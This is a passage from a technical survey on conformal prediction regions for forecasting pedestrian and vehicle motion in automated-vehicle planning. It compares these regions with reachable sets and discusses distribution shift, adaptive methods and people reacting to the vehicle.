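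They write that this result confirms the theorem, but the controller departed from it in three ways. First, they had few calibration trajectories, so they divided the failure rate by 30 although a run had 60 steps. The union bound therefore gives only 90% for a full run. By the minimum formula, 1,199 trajectories would have been enough for 60 steps, with discs as large as the largest recorded error. Second, for each forecast distance, they used the smallest radius found at any time during the run. Third, they let the controller violate the distance constraint at a penalty, because the simulated car did not move exactly as the model predicted and the controller would otherwise have found no plan at some steps. The single violation is still encouraging evidence about the controller. The 95% upper bound on the true violation rate is 4.7%, for one simulated junction and pedestrians with pre-recorded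 trajectories.

### Regions that fit the errors better

The regions so far are discs because the score is a plain distance. A different score gives a different shape with the same guarantee, as long as engineers choose the shape without using the calibration data.

Cars mostly deviate from a forecast along the road rather than across it, so an ellipse needs less area than a disc for the same coverage. Chugh and Dorn measure each error in standard deviations of the forecaster's own covariance, so the region is an ellipse, and they calibrate its scale separately for each time step. They used 685 calibration samples from highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways, and forecast 5 s ahead. With a target of 95%, two versions of their forecaster covered 95.39% and 95.72% of positions, with mean widths of 2.11 m and 2.61 m. The more accurate version had the narrower regions. Coverage of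 whole trajectories would be lower, because the 5% of misses at each step can fall on different trajectories.

In *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction*, Li, Guo and Li (2026) use an ellipse for each pedestrian in a simulated crowd. They learn its shape from earlier forecast errors for that person and keep adjusting its size. Compared with discs adjusted in the same way, the ellipses reduced the mean area from 0.885 to 0.352 m² and raised coverage by 2.6 to 6.1 percentage points. Coverage was still 79% to 88%, below the 90% target. The usual guarantee did not apply because the people moved differently from those in the training data and the software capped the size of the regions.

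A single ellipse around an average forecast is a poor fit at junctions, because a car may turn left, turn right or drive straight on, and the ellipse has to include the space between the three routes. In *Multi-Modal Conformal Prediction Regions with Simple Structures by Optimizing Convex Shape Templates*, Tumu, Cleaveland and colleagues (2023) use half of their held-out data to find clusters of errors and fit a small ellipse, rectangle or convex polygon to each. A new error's score is its scaled distance from the shape that fits it best. They then use the other half of the data to determine how much to enlarge or shrink all the shapes. A badly chosen shape makes the regions larger than necessary but does not reduce coverage.

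The test used a simulated junction where cars went left, right or straight on with equal probability and the forecaster assumed a constant turning rate. At 5 s ahead and 90% coverage, the polygons covered 69% less area than a circle, the ellipses 67% less and the rectangles 59% less. The test suited the method unusually well because every car approached the same junction in the same way, so the errors always fell into the same three clusters. Across a city with junctions of many shapes, the clusters would be less distinct.

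Zhang and Alanwar build regions around the modes of their zonotope forecaster, so the regions can adapt to each scene. To score a trajectory, they take the mode that fits it best, ignore any error within that mode's bounded drift, and divide the remaining error by the forecast noise. The score is the largest value over all steps and both coordinates, so the resulting region is a union of boxes that covers whole trajectories. They compared it with a single conformal box and with conformal boxes around the modes of a Gaussian mixture, at a target coverage of 90%.

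Each forecast has 12 steps with two coordinates each, so the reported volumes are 24-dimensional and hard to picture. For each volume, the table gives the side length of a 24-dimensional cube with the same volume, which is a rough average width per step.

| Data and horizon | Region | Coverage | Equivalent width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians (ETH/UCY), 4.8 s | Zonotope modes | 90.3% | 2.6 m |
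| | Gaussian-mixture modes | 88.4% | 3.8 m |
| | Single box | 89.0% | 4.4 m |
| Vehicles (Argoverse 2), 6 s | Zonotope modes | 90.1% | 7.9 m |
| | Gaussian-mixture modes | 90.1% | 30 m |
| | Single box | 90.0% | 38 m |

The zonotope regions are much smaller for vehicles, although at 7.9 m they are still wider than two lanes. The mixture's boxes were smaller in one of the five pedestrian scenes, HOTEL, at about 3.0 m wide compared with 4.3 m for the zonotopes. But they covered only 84.6% of trajectories there, compared with 93.0% for the zonotopes, so they were smaller partly because they missed more people.

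Junctions remain difficult even when each kind of scene is calibrated separately. *Scenario-aware Uncertainty Quantification for Trajectory Prediction with Statistical Guarantees* (2025) came very close to its coverage targets of 80% to 95% for whole trajectories, but its regions at junctions had average areas of 303 to 1,312 m². In one example, the forecaster expected a car to go straight when it was about to turn left. Calibration cannot correct such a mistake, so it enlarges the regions until they contain enough of the actual trajectories to meet the target.

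### Conformal sets and reachable sets compared

| | Reachable set | Conformal set |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Current state with error bounds, motion model, limits, map | Forecaster, calibration data, chosen failure rate |
| Main assumption | The person respects every limit in the model | The new case is exchangeable with the calibration data |
| What determines the size | The most extreme motion within the limits | The forecaster's errors and the chosen coverage |
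| Guarantee | Contains every motion within the limits | Contains the true motion in at least a share 1 − δ of cases, on average |

A reachable set can be much larger than a conformal region. A car on a motorway at 30 m/s would travel 150 m in 5 s at constant speed, but if it brakes at 8 m/s², it stops after 56 m. Its reachable set at 5 s therefore extends 94 m behind the constant-speed position, whereas Chugh and Dorn's conformal regions have a mean width of 2 to 3 m.

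The conformal region can be that small because it may leave out emergency braking. If fewer than one driver in 20 brakes hard, a 95% region can reach its coverage without including any of them. A fail-safe trajectory is meant to handle those drivers, so a 95% region is a poor basis for checking it. The region is more useful for the long, comfortable part of a plan, where a planner would otherwise rely on a single forecast with no stated error rate.

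Conformal sets have an advantage over reachable sets where the assumed limits on people's motion are doubtful, as they were for pedestrians on the drives near Munich. If those limits are wrong, the theory of reachable sets gives no rate at which people leave the set. Calibration data from the same streets would include joggers and reflect errors in the forecaster's map and sensors, as long as the recordings accurately show where people went.

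If the limits hold, reachable sets remain valid however far the vehicle drives, whereas a conformal failure rate applies to each new case. With a rate of 5% per junction and independent misses, the probability of at least one miss in 20 junctions is 64%, although most misses do no harm. An engineer can choose a rate of one in 10,000, but the radius is then the largest error in 9,999 recordings, or close to it in a larger sample. Some of those recordings may well contain an emergency stop, in which case the conformal region loses much of its size advantage over the reachable set.

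Engineers can also combine conformal prediction with reachability analysis. If a person is certain to respect the physical limits, the reachable set always contains that person, so removing the part of a conformal disc that lies outside the set does not reduce coverage. The constant-speed forecaster's 24 m disc would lose the places that no car could reach. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) instead uses conformal bounds for whole trajectories within reachability analysis. The resulting sets are useful when the exact equations of motion are unknown, but their guarantee is again probabilistic.

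## When does the stated coverage fail to hold?

Conformal coverage is an average over everyone the vehicle meets and over all the calibration sets the engineers might have collected, so it can be much lower for one kind of pedestrian or with an unrepresentative calibration set. If people on the road behave differently from those in the recordings, the average itself can also fall below the stated level.

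### An average over people and recordings

Like the Gaussian ellipses discussed earlier, a conformal disc can reach its target coverage on average and still cover some behaviours poorly. Suppose that of 1,100 pedestrians, 1,000 keep walking straight and 100 turn suddenly, and that the discs contain 99% of those who walk straight and 55% of those who turn. Overall coverage is 95%, but 45 of the 55 pedestrians who leave their discs are people who turned. A sudden turn near the kerb often leads into the road, so the misses are concentrated among the people the vehicle most needs to predict.

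Engineers can guarantee coverage for a group by calibrating on recordings of that group alone. For 95% coverage, they need at least 19 recordings from each group. This works well for groups that the vehicle can recognize in advance, such as cyclists or people near a crossing, because each group gets its own radius. But nobody knows in advance who will turn, so a radius calibrated on people who turned has to apply to everyone. That restores 95% coverage for sudden turns but makes the discs larger around people who walk straight on.

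A guarantee can also refer to the one calibration set that the engineers have. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* reports 1,000 trials of the crude constant-speed forecaster on nuScenes. Each trial drew 1,000 trajectories to calibrate the disc for 90% coverage after 6 s, then tested it on the other 48,787. Coverage averaged 90.1%, but only 55.4% of the calibration sets produced a disc that covered at least 90%.

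A larger radius makes such an unlucky calibration set less likely, and the increase needed is small when there are many recordings. For a two-level guarantee, in which at most a share β of calibration sets fall short, one formula takes the radius at level 1 − δ + √(ln(1/β) / (2K)) instead of 1 − δ, where K is the number of recordings. With K = 1,000 and δ = β = 0.1, the level rises from 90% to 93.4%. The radius grew from 24.0 m to 26.8 m, and all the calibration sets then reached 90% coverage. An exact calculation with the binomial distribution gave a radius of only 24.8 m and reached 90% coverage in 89.0% of trials, which is within random variation of the intended 90% of trials.

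Ideally, 95% coverage would hold in the planner's exact situation, with this pedestrian at this kerb, walking at this speed and looking at a phone. No method can guarantee that from recordings alone, unless its regions may be uselessly large, because the recordings will hardly ever contain exactly the same situation and so cannot rule out enormous errors there. Engineers have to settle for coverage over groups of situations broad enough to contain a reasonable number of recordings, and within each group the coverage is again an average.

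### Calibrated on straight driving, tested on turns

All these guarantees assume that the vehicle meets the same kind of traffic as in the calibration data. The disc in the example would cover only 77% of pedestrians outside a school where half of them turn suddenly. Such a difference between the calibration data and the traffic on the road is called a distribution shift.

The nuScenes researchers deliberately created a shift by calibrating on vehicles that drove straight and testing on vehicles that turned. The constant-speed forecaster extends every path in a straight line, so its errors are larger in turns. The 90th-percentile error was 20.2 m for straight driving and 29.7 m for turning. The nominal 90% disc had a radius of 20.3 m and covered only 66.9% of turning vehicles, and none of the 1,000 calibration sets reached 90%. More recordings of straight driving would not have helped, because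 they would only have made the 20.2 m estimate more precise. The split is extreme, since recordings from ordinary streets include turns, but a fleet calibrated mostly on main roads would face a milder version of the same shift at junctions.

A change of city mattered much less, with the 90th percentile of the error differing by only 0.2 m between Boston and Singapore. The researchers explain that constant-speed prediction errors depend on how vehicles move rather than where they are. A learned forecaster can depend more on the place. Zhang and Alanwar trained their zonotope forecaster on nuScenes and used it without retraining for collision warnings on another driving dataset, nuPlan. Over all road users, its warnings ranked a dangerous case above a harmless one only 51.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

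### A new scene with its own calibration data

The same paper seems to show that conformal coverage holds in a new location. Zhang and Alanwar trained the forecaster on four of the five ETH/UCY pedestrian scenes and tested it on the fifth, holding out each scene in turn. With a target of 90%, coverage ranged from 89.5% to 94.5% and averaged 90.9%. They present this as evidence of robustness to distribution shift.

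But they split the recordings of each unseen scene in half, calibrated on one half and measured coverage on the other. Although the forecaster was trained on other scenes, the calibration and test cases came from the same scene, so coverage of about 90% was to be expected. The result confirms that a forecaster can be recalibrated for a new street with recordings from that street. Testing whether a calibration carries over to a new street would require calibrating on the first four scenes and measuring coverage on the fifth.

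Exchangeable cases must all have the same distribution, because swapping any two of them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Zhang and Alanwar are therefore mistaken when they justify the test by writing that the guarantee needs exchangeability but "not identical distributions". Exchangeable cases can still depend on each other. When cards are dealt from a shuffled pack, for example, each card affects what can follow, yet every position is equally likely to hold the ace of spades. A pedestrian from a street with different habits follows a different distribution, so that case is not exchangeable with the others.

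In a second test, which does involve a real shift, Zhang and Alanwar calibrated on nuScenes vehicles moving slower than 5 m/s and tested on 8,644 faster ones. Coverage was 89.7% for other slow vehicles and 99.8% for fast ones, so the regions for fast vehicles were larger than necessary. They attribute the higher coverage to fast traffic being more predictable. The forecaster's noise estimate may also have contributed, because it grows steeply with speed and widens the regions.

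The conclusion that coverage never falls short under a change of speed is based on a test in only one direction, with calibration on slow vehicles and testing on fast ones. Fast vehicles had lower scores, so calibrating on them would have given a smaller threshold, which would have covered slow vehicles less than 90% of the time.

### Reweighting the recordings

If engineers know how the mix of situations differs on the new road, they can give each recording a different weight. Tibshirani and co-authors worked out this method in 2019. The weight of recording i is the ratio

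w_i = p_new(x_i) / p_cal(x_i),

where x_i describes the situation, p_new is how common it is on the new road, and p_cal is how common it was during calibration. The radius C is the smallest value for which

Σ w_i (over recordings with error R_i ≤ C) ≥ (1 − δ) (w_1 + … + w_K + w_new).

The new case counts in the total on the right but not in the sum on the left, because its error is still unknown. If all weights are equal, the formula gives the ordinary conformal radius.

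Suppose 10% of the pedestrians in the recordings were running, and a disc covers 98% of walkers and 68% of runners, or 95% overall. Outside a railway station where 40% of people run, the same disc covers only 86%. Giving each recorded runner a weight of 4 and each walker a weight of 2/3 matches the station's mix, and the disc must then be larger to cover 95%. The uneven weights make the estimate less precise, so 1,000 recordings give about the same precision as 500 equally weighted ones.

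Reweighting requires that runners near the station are as hard to forecast as runners in the recordings. If those near the station also swerve more, the weights cannot correct for it. Reweighting also fails for situations missing from the recordings. No weighting of vehicles driving straight can represent a turning vehicle, so reweighting could not have fixed the nuScenes example.

### Enlarging the region for a bounded shift

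Robust conformal prediction instead assumes a limit on how much the errors can change. In one version, all but a share ρ of the errors may change by at most η metres, and the share ρ may change by any amount. The radius becomes

C_rob = Q(1 − δ + ρ + (2 + ρ − δ)/K) + η,

where Q(p) is the calibration error at level p. The last term inside the brackets is a small correction for the limited number of recordings. If a radius covered a share 1 − δ + ρ of the original cases, it still covers at least 1 − δ after the shift once it has grown by η, because at most a share ρ of the cases have changed by more than that. If ρ is as large as δ, the radius is infinite. A 95% guarantee cannot survive if 5% of people might do anything at all.

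For turning vehicles, the nuScenes researchers used η = 5 m and ρ = 0.05. The formula then takes roughly the 95th percentile of the straight-driving errors, about 25 m, and adds 5 m.

| Region calibrated on straight driving | Allowed shift | Mean coverage of turning vehicles | Calibration sets reaching 90% | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 66.9% | 0% | 20.3 m |
| Robust | 5 m, 0.05 | 90.5% | 65.7% | 30.2 m |
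| Robust, two-level guarantee | 5 m, 0.05 | 96.9% | 100% | 36.7 m |
| Robust, two-level guarantee | 8 m | 91.8% | 96.6% | 31.1 m |

Coverage recovered, but the disc more than doubled in area. The correction also required knowing the size of the shift beforehand. The paper treats η and ρ as inputs and describes estimating them from data as an open problem.

The last row shows how easily a wrong value can go unnoticed. The calculation assumes that no part of the error distribution moved by more than 8 m, but the 90th percentile moved by 9.5 m. The region reached its target only because the allowance for unlucky calibration sets added almost 3 m. An engineer could check the 8 m limit only with recordings of turning vehicles. With enough of those recordings, ordinary calibration on them would give a radius of about 29.7 m without any assumption about the shift.

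### Synthetic errors for a changed environment

Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, try to keep the enlargement small by starting from calibration data that already resemble the new environment. They assume the vehicle can measure a quantity that indicates how people are behaving, such as traffic density. They train a generative model on varied recordings to learn how forecast errors depend on this quantity. While driving, the vehicle measures the quantity, generates synthetic errors to match it, and calibrates on those. It then enlarges the regions to allow for the remaining difference between synthetic and real errors. They give each drive a single score, so one calibration covers every forecast in that drive.

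They tested this in a simulated two-lane corridor where a vehicle had to get past two moving obstacles. In ten environments, the obstacles headed for different sideways positions, and the measured quantity was their average sideways speed over a short initial period. The generative model learned from five of the environments. Rahaman and colleagues compared four ways of setting the regions, with a coverage target of 90%:

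- With calibration data from one fixed environment, the vehicle often violated the safety distance when it followed its first plan to the end.
- Synthetic errors without enlargement also led to violations.
- Synthetic errors with an enlargement estimated from test data kept coverage at the target and safety nearly perfect in all ten environments.
- An enlargement computed from a mathematical bound on the generative model's error did equally well.

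Replanning reduced collisions even where coverage had dropped, so a low collision rate with replanning is weak evidence that the regions were right.

The size of the shift remains the difficulty, and Rahaman and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know it without prior knowledge. Both kinds of enlargement need some data from the new environment. If there are none, the method uses data from the most similar known environments. This worked in their tests, but four of the five environments that the generative model was not trained on lay between ones it was trained on. If the environment changes in a way that the measured quantity does not reflect, such as in whether drivers give way, the synthetic errors will be wrong without warning. The computation may also be too slow. Rahaman and colleagues report less than 0.5 s per planning step with 500 to 1,000 synthetic samples, while a step in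 their simulation lasts 0.125 s.

### Adjusting after every forecast

Adaptive conformal prediction needs no estimate of the shift. It watches whether each region contained the true position and changes the next region accordingly. Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues (2022) use it in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents*. At each step t, the radius is the recent forecast error at level 1 − δ_t, and the algorithm updates the working failure rate δ_t by

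δ_(t+1) = δ_t + γ (δ − e_t),

where e_t is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and γ sets how strongly the algorithm reacts. With δ = 5% and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers δ_t by 0.95 percentage points, which enlarges the next region. Each success raises it by 0.05 points, so 19 successes cancel one miss.

Adding up these changes over T steps gives the average miss rate:

(1/T) Σ e_t = δ + (δ_1 − δ_(T+1)) / (γT) ≤ δ + (δ_1 + γ) / (γT).

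The inequality holds because δ_t cannot fall below −γ. Once δ_t reaches zero, the region becomes unlimited, so the next forecast cannot miss and δ_t rises again. If the algorithm starts at 5%, the average miss rate is at most 11% after 100 steps and 5.6% after 1,000. The inequality holds for any sequence of errors, so the method does not require exchangeability.

A planner can't use an unlimited region, so Dixit and colleagues cap the radius at the largest error possible given the obstacle's maximum acceleration. In the worst case, the guarantee then depends on a physical limit, as a reachable set does.

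The method was tested on a simulated drone dodging a Frisbee, not on road users. The drone made a new plan 20 times a second, each covering the next half second. For a failure rate of 2.5%, the tests included 1,000 simulations with each of three ways of estimating the uncertainty.

| Method | Planner found a feasible plan | Frisbee avoided when feasible | Average closest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
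| Adaptive conformal prediction | 83.8% | 99.2% | 2.91 |
| Resampling of past errors | 87.4% | 100% | 14.2 |
| Gaussian error model (Kalman filter) | 97.1% | 100% | 5.27 |

Dixit and colleagues count it as an advantage that the adaptive regions let the drone pass much closer. But they measure success only in simulations where the planner found a feasible plan, and with adaptive regions it found none in 16% of all simulations. They attribute this to sudden jumps in the size of the regions when γ is too large. If those failures are counted, the simple Gaussian model did better. With a target failure rate of 5%, all three methods avoided the Frisbee whenever the planner found a feasible plan, but with adaptive regions it found one in only 80.9% of simulations.

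Guo, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *CoCoNav*, deal with missing plans in a robot that moves through crowds. Their planner may violate the regions at a penalty, so it nearly always returns something. A separate check then compares that plan with the regions, tries a list of slower and turning manoeuvres if the plan fails, and brakes if they fail too. Over T steps, they prove that

share of steps too close to a person ≤ δ + r_T + share with an untracked person + share with no certified action.

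This counts perception failures and missing plans instead of assuming they don't happen. But the extra term r_T shrinks only about as fast as 1/ln T. It scales with a constant in the update rule, and when that constant is 1, r_T is still about 11 percentage points after a million steps.

### The next pedestrian

A method can have a low long-run miss rate and still be certain to miss at a particular moment. For example, an algorithm could repeatedly output 19 unlimited regions followed by an empty one. Its long-run coverage would be exactly 95%, but every twentieth region would be certain to miss. The adaptive rule is more sensible, but this algorithm would satisfy the same guarantee.

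The adaptive rule also shrinks its regions when traffic is calm. After 100 successes in a row with γ = 0.01, δ_t has risen from 5% to 10%. The recent errors all come from people who were easy to predict, and the next region covers only 90% of those errors. If the next pedestrian suddenly runs into the road, a large region is necessary, but the rule produces its smallest one.

The algorithm then needs time to adjust. Starting from δ_t = 5%, its prediction region can miss up to six times in a row before it becomes unlimited. At ten updates a second, a pedestrian walking at 1.5 m/s covers 0.9 m in that time. With γ = 0.001, the region could miss 53 times in a row, which takes more than 5 s. A larger γ shortens the delay but causes the jumps in region size that left the drone without a plan.

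The theorem of Dixit and colleagues also covers only forecasts one step ahead, which is 0.05 s in their simulation. The error of a forecast 2 s ahead is known only after 2 s, so feedback on longer forecasts arrives late. A guarantee for the next 0.05 s cannot show that a car that needs 2.5 s to stop will stop in time.

Rahaman and colleagues prefer robust regions because the guarantee applies to each drive rather than to a long-run average. That guarantee is still an average over the drives possible in that environment, and it requires a correct bound on the shift. Rahaman and colleagues leave shifts caused by the vehicle's driving to future work, whereas the long-run bounds of Dixit and Guo hold even when people change their behaviour in response to the vehicle.

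## What happens when people react to the vehicle?

An automated vehicle can change what people do by driving differently. Suppose engineers record pedestrians at a crossing while their car always approaches at 3 m/s. Nearly everyone walks on at 1.5 m/s, and a disc of radius 0.4 m around the constant-speed forecast for 2 s ahead contains 95% of them. Because the disc is so small, the planner finds gaps that it can drive through at 10 m/s. But when the car approaches that fast, 40% of pedestrians stop at the kerb to let it pass. Someone who stops at once is 3 m behind the forecast position after 2 s, so the disc now contains only about 57% of pedestrians.

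The engineers could record new data around the fast car, which would raise the radius to 3 m. The planner would then have so little room that it would slow the car to 3 m/s. People would walk on again, and a radius of 0.4 m would be enough. If the engineers shrank the disc to that radius, the car would speed up and the cycle would start over.

*Who Moved My Distribution?* uses the term endogenous distribution shift for this loop, because the vehicle causes the change in behaviour. Recording more pedestrians around the slow car would not help, since pedestrians who meet a slow car are not exchangeable with those who meet a fast one. Tests on recorded traffic do not reveal the problem, because replayed pedestrians do not respond to the vehicle.

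### Reusing the old recordings

Engineers could try to reweight their existing recordings to match the car's new policy, the rule by which it chooses its commands. *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) uses this approach to compute joint regions for all road users from data recorded under the old policy. The regions reached their target coverage in simulated multi-agent tasks and in a racing environment for model cars.

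The weight of a recording is the probability of the car's actions under the new policy divided by their probability under the old one. Over a long drive, the ratios for individual commands multiply. If each of 20 commands is 1.2 times as likely under the new policy, the recording gets a weight of about 38, and a few such recordings can dominate the result. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes evaluating such ratios in high-dimensional spaces as a practical obstacle to these methods. Reweighting also cannot help evaluate a policy that drives fast if the car never drove fast in the recordings.

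### Recalibrating after every change of plan

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, instead collect new data each time the plan changes, and change the plan only as far as the old data allow:

1. Start with a radius r₀ that is large enough to be safe, and compute a plan that keeps this distance from the forecast.
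2. Execute the plan many times and record how people move.
3. Compute the conformal radius q from these recordings.
4. Add a margin for how much people could change their motion under the next plan. Compute that plan with the enlarged radius and return to step 2.

The margin makes each new plan safe before the car has executed it. Write π_j for the car's commands in round j, and let β be the most that a person's position can change per unit of change in those commands. The next radius must satisfy

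r_(j+1) ≥ q_j + β ‖π_(j+1) − π_j‖.

If a pedestrian would have stayed within q_j of the forecast under the old plan, and the new plan shifts them by at most the second term, they stay within r_(j+1) under the new plan.

The next plan depends on the next radius, so the radius appears on both sides. Software can search for the smallest value that works. There is also a formula if the planner's commands change by at most L per metre of radius. With κ = βL, and a recalibrated radius no larger than the old one, the smallest safe value is

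r_(j+1) = (q_j + κ r_j) / (1 + κ).

This is a weighted average of the old radius and the recalibrated radius q_j. With an old radius of 8 m, a recalibrated radius of 1.31 m and κ = 0.6, the next radius is 3.8 m. If the recalibrated radius is larger than the old one, a similar formula sets the next radius above q_j to allow for people's reaction to the more cautious plan. Both formulas require κ < 1.

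Coverage in each round does not depend on whether the radius settles. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues prove that it settles if κ < 1/3 and some radius reproduces itself, meaning that planning with that radius leads to behaviour that requires exactly the same radius. If the planner at the crossing could choose only between 3 m/s and 10 m/s, no such radius would exist.

*Who Moved My Distribution?* also recalibrates repeatedly, but without the margin. In simulations with two and three interacting agents, its method raised success rates by up to 9.6% over other conformal methods. However, the method guarantees coverage only once the behaviour has stopped changing.

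### A pedestrian who follows a formula

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues tested their method on a simulated car and pedestrian over 5 s. The pedestrian walks at 0.5 m/s, and a formula pushes them directly away from the car at

1 / (1 + s²) m/s,

where s is the distance between them in metres. The push is 0.5 m/s at 1 m and 0.1 m/s at 3 m. The forecaster deliberately ignores it. The target was 90% coverage of the whole trajectory, with 1,000 runs per round. To allow for unlucky recordings, the method uses the 939th smallest error as q instead of roughly the 900th.

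With the margin, the radius shrank from its large initial value and settled near 0.78 m. Coverage stayed at the target throughout, as did the share of runs in which the car kept at least 0.8 m from the pedestrian. Without the margin, recalibration let coverage fall almost to zero in the early rounds, though it recovered once the radius stabilized. Two methods that calibrated only once had final radii near 0.54 m and more efficient plans, but their coverage also fell almost to zero.

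A difference of 0.24 m matters this much partly because the simulated pedestrians vary so little. After 5 s, the random part of their motion has a standard deviation of only about 0.11 m in each direction, so a radius slightly too small misses nearly all of them. A smaller radius also lets the car pass closer, which strengthens the push. Real pedestrians vary more, so coverage would probably decline more gradually as the radius shrinks.

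The formula always pushes people away from the car, so when a prediction misses, the pedestrian has typically moved further out of the car's way. Near-zero coverage therefore does not mean that the car hit nearly every pedestrian. But a real pedestrian might speed up to cross first, or freeze in the road, and a prediction error of the same size could then end in a collision.

In a second simulation, one drone flew among five others, and collisions again did not depend on coverage. The radius shrank from 8 m to about 1 m, and coverage stayed above 90%. None of the four methods compared caused a collision, even those without the margin. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues explain that the other drones had learned to avoid collisions in training and hardly changed their behaviour when the plan changed. The simulation used κ = 0.6, so the paper's convergence theorem did not apply, but the radius still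 settled.

The evidence on collisions is better for robots that work as a team. Cherenson and Panagou (2026), in *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems*, simulated six robots that had to keep formation while avoiding obstacles. They calibrated the errors in each robot's model of its own acceleration and updated the safety margins ten times, using 300 missions each time. Coverage stayed above the 90% target when they allowed for the change in behaviour. When they didn't, it fell below the target after the first update and fewer robots avoided the obstacles. However, engineers know the control software of such robots, so the robots' reactions are much easier to bound than those of pedestrians.

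### Can anyone bound a human reaction?

The guarantee depends on β, which Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues calculate from how strongly each person's motion depends on the car at every time step. They acknowledge that this calculation can be far too cautious because β grows exponentially with the horizon. For their simulated pedestrian, the formula gives a β of about 190 if the car never comes closer than 0.8 m. This would allow a 1 m/s change in the car's velocity to move the pedestrian by 190 m within 5 s. The real difference cannot be more than about 10 m, because the car's effect on the pedestrian's velocity never exceeds 1 m/s.

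With β = 190, κ would be far above 1, and the formula for the next radius would not work. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues suggest estimating β and L from data instead, by comparing the plans and the resulting trajectories for a range of radii. The guarantee could then also fail if the data do not include the strongest reaction.

A real pedestrian may have no finite β. Someone might keep walking in front of a car approaching at 8.0 m/s but wait for one approaching at 8.1 m/s. After 2 s, the pedestrian's positions in the two cases differ by 3 m, so β must be at least 30 m per m/s. If the decision changes between 8.00 and 8.01 m/s, β must be at least 300 m per m/s.

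Averaging over many people helps only partly. A small increase in the car's speed may make only a few more people stop, so the mix of behaviour changes gradually. But if the share who stop rises from 4% to 6%, the radius for 95% coverage jumps from roughly 0.5 m to 3 m. The convergence proofs of both iterative methods do not cover such jumps.

The method also needs a lot of data. Each round in the pedestrian study uses 1,000 runs of the same plan, which is easy in a simulator but hard to arrange on a street. Each calibration has up to a 5% chance of falling short of 90% coverage, so over 20 rounds the chance that at least one falls short could be as high as 64%. The first radius also has to be safe before the car has collected any data. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues suggest choosing one so large that it holds for any plan the car might follow, which in practice means relying on a worst-case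 limit on human motion.

The 2025 method also fixes all the commands for the 5 s in advance. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) extends it to controllers that respond to new measurements, and gives an example of the loop with no people in it. A system has to keep its position x at or above zero. The controller's model predicts that a positive command raises x, but the command actually lowers x. During calibration the command is always negative, so x rises and the system stays safe. The engineers measure the model's error in these runs and add it to the controller as a safety margin. Near x = 0, the margin makes the controller choose a positive command, which pushes x below zero. The model's error at that point is twice the margin.

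### Simulating the response to each plan

A vehicle could instead predict people's reactions with a simulator while it is driving. *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) does this for a robot in a crowd. The robot first makes a plan as if the forecast were exact. It then runs several simulations of people responding as it follows this plan, computes conformal radii from the forecast errors in those simulations, and plans again with the new radii. It can repeat this cycle before it moves. Because the responses are simulated, it needs no recordings of real people responding to each plan.

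The simulated people follow ORCA, a standard rule by which everyone adjusts their velocity to avoid collisions. Huang and colleagues ran 100 test cases with ten people. The robot planned 1.25 s ahead and executed the whole plan before making a new one.

| Method | Reached goal without collision | Coverage | Time to goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction-aware radii, three cycles | 98% | 93% | 11.1 s |
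| Fixed radii from simulations without the robot | 99% | 85% | 11.4 s |
| Adaptive conformal prediction, cautious version | 98% | 91% | 11.7 s |
| Robot follows ORCA, no forecast | 99% | – | 17.5 s |

Coverage here means that a person stayed within the radii at all five forecast steps. Simulating the reaction raised coverage by eight percentage points over the fixed radii without slowing the robot. It did not make collisions rarer, as the success rates differed by only one case in 100. When the robot replanned after every step, it reached the goal in all 100 cases with the fixed radii and in 97 with the interaction-aware radii, with coverage of 82% and 90% respectively.

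The formal guarantee is weaker than these results. It holds only if the cycle converges, meaning that the last plan causes the same behaviour as the one before it. The probability of staying clear of N people over T steps is then at least 1 − αNT, where α is the failure rate for one person at one step. With α = 5%, ten people and five steps, this lower bound is −1.5, so the theorem guarantees nothing. A 95% guarantee would need α = 0.1%, and therefore larger radii.

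The test also suited the method, because the people in the crowd followed the same rule as those in the robot's simulator. One cycle worked about as well as three or ten, which Huang and colleagues attribute to this match. They expect real people to differ from the simulation and leave testing with real people to future work. People who follow ORCA always help to avoid a collision, but someone looking at a phone probably would not. Radii calibrated on cooperative people could be too small for that person, and further cycles with the same simulator would not correct the error.

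### Reactions inside a reachable set

A reachable set based on physical limits avoids the loop because its size does not depend on the ego vehicle's plan. A pedestrian who moves within those limits stays inside the set, whether they slow down for a fast car or hurry to cross ahead of it, so engineers do not have to recalibrate the set when they change the planner.

Sets based on physical limits are larger, however. Apart from small random disturbances, the simulated pedestrian who is pushed away from the car never moves faster than 1.5 m/s. A set based on a speed limit of 2 m/s would therefore contain practically every reaction, but its radius would be 10 m after 5 s, compared with 0.78 m for the iterative method. Physical limits also don't account for helpful reactions, such as stepping aside, and this omission contributes to the freezing robot problem.

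Some limits are more reliable than others when people react to the vehicle. The limit set by tyre friction doesn't depend on how the ego vehicle drives, but a pedestrian startled by a fast car may jump back or sprint and exceed the pedestrian acceleration limit of 1 m/s². Engineers who take this limit from recordings of people walking undisturbed repeat the mistake of calibrating around a slow car.

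Traffic rules depend even more on how others respond to the ego vehicle. The safe-gap and right-of-way rules depend on other drivers leaving it room and yielding, and an emergency stop is safe only if the driver behind reacts in time. The ego vehicle's caution could make some of these responses less likely. If drivers learn that automated cars always brake for them, more of them may cut in closely.

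### A car cannot drive through the one ahead

Other vehicles also react to each other, and this can make the sets smaller. Koschi and Althoff, in *Interaction-Aware Occupancy Prediction of Road Vehicles*, consider roads with a single lane in each direction. Their algorithm first predicts every vehicle separately. A fast car behind a slow truck then gets a set that extends beyond the truck's, although the car cannot get past. The algorithm therefore cuts the car's set so that

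front of follower's set = front of leader's set − length of leader.

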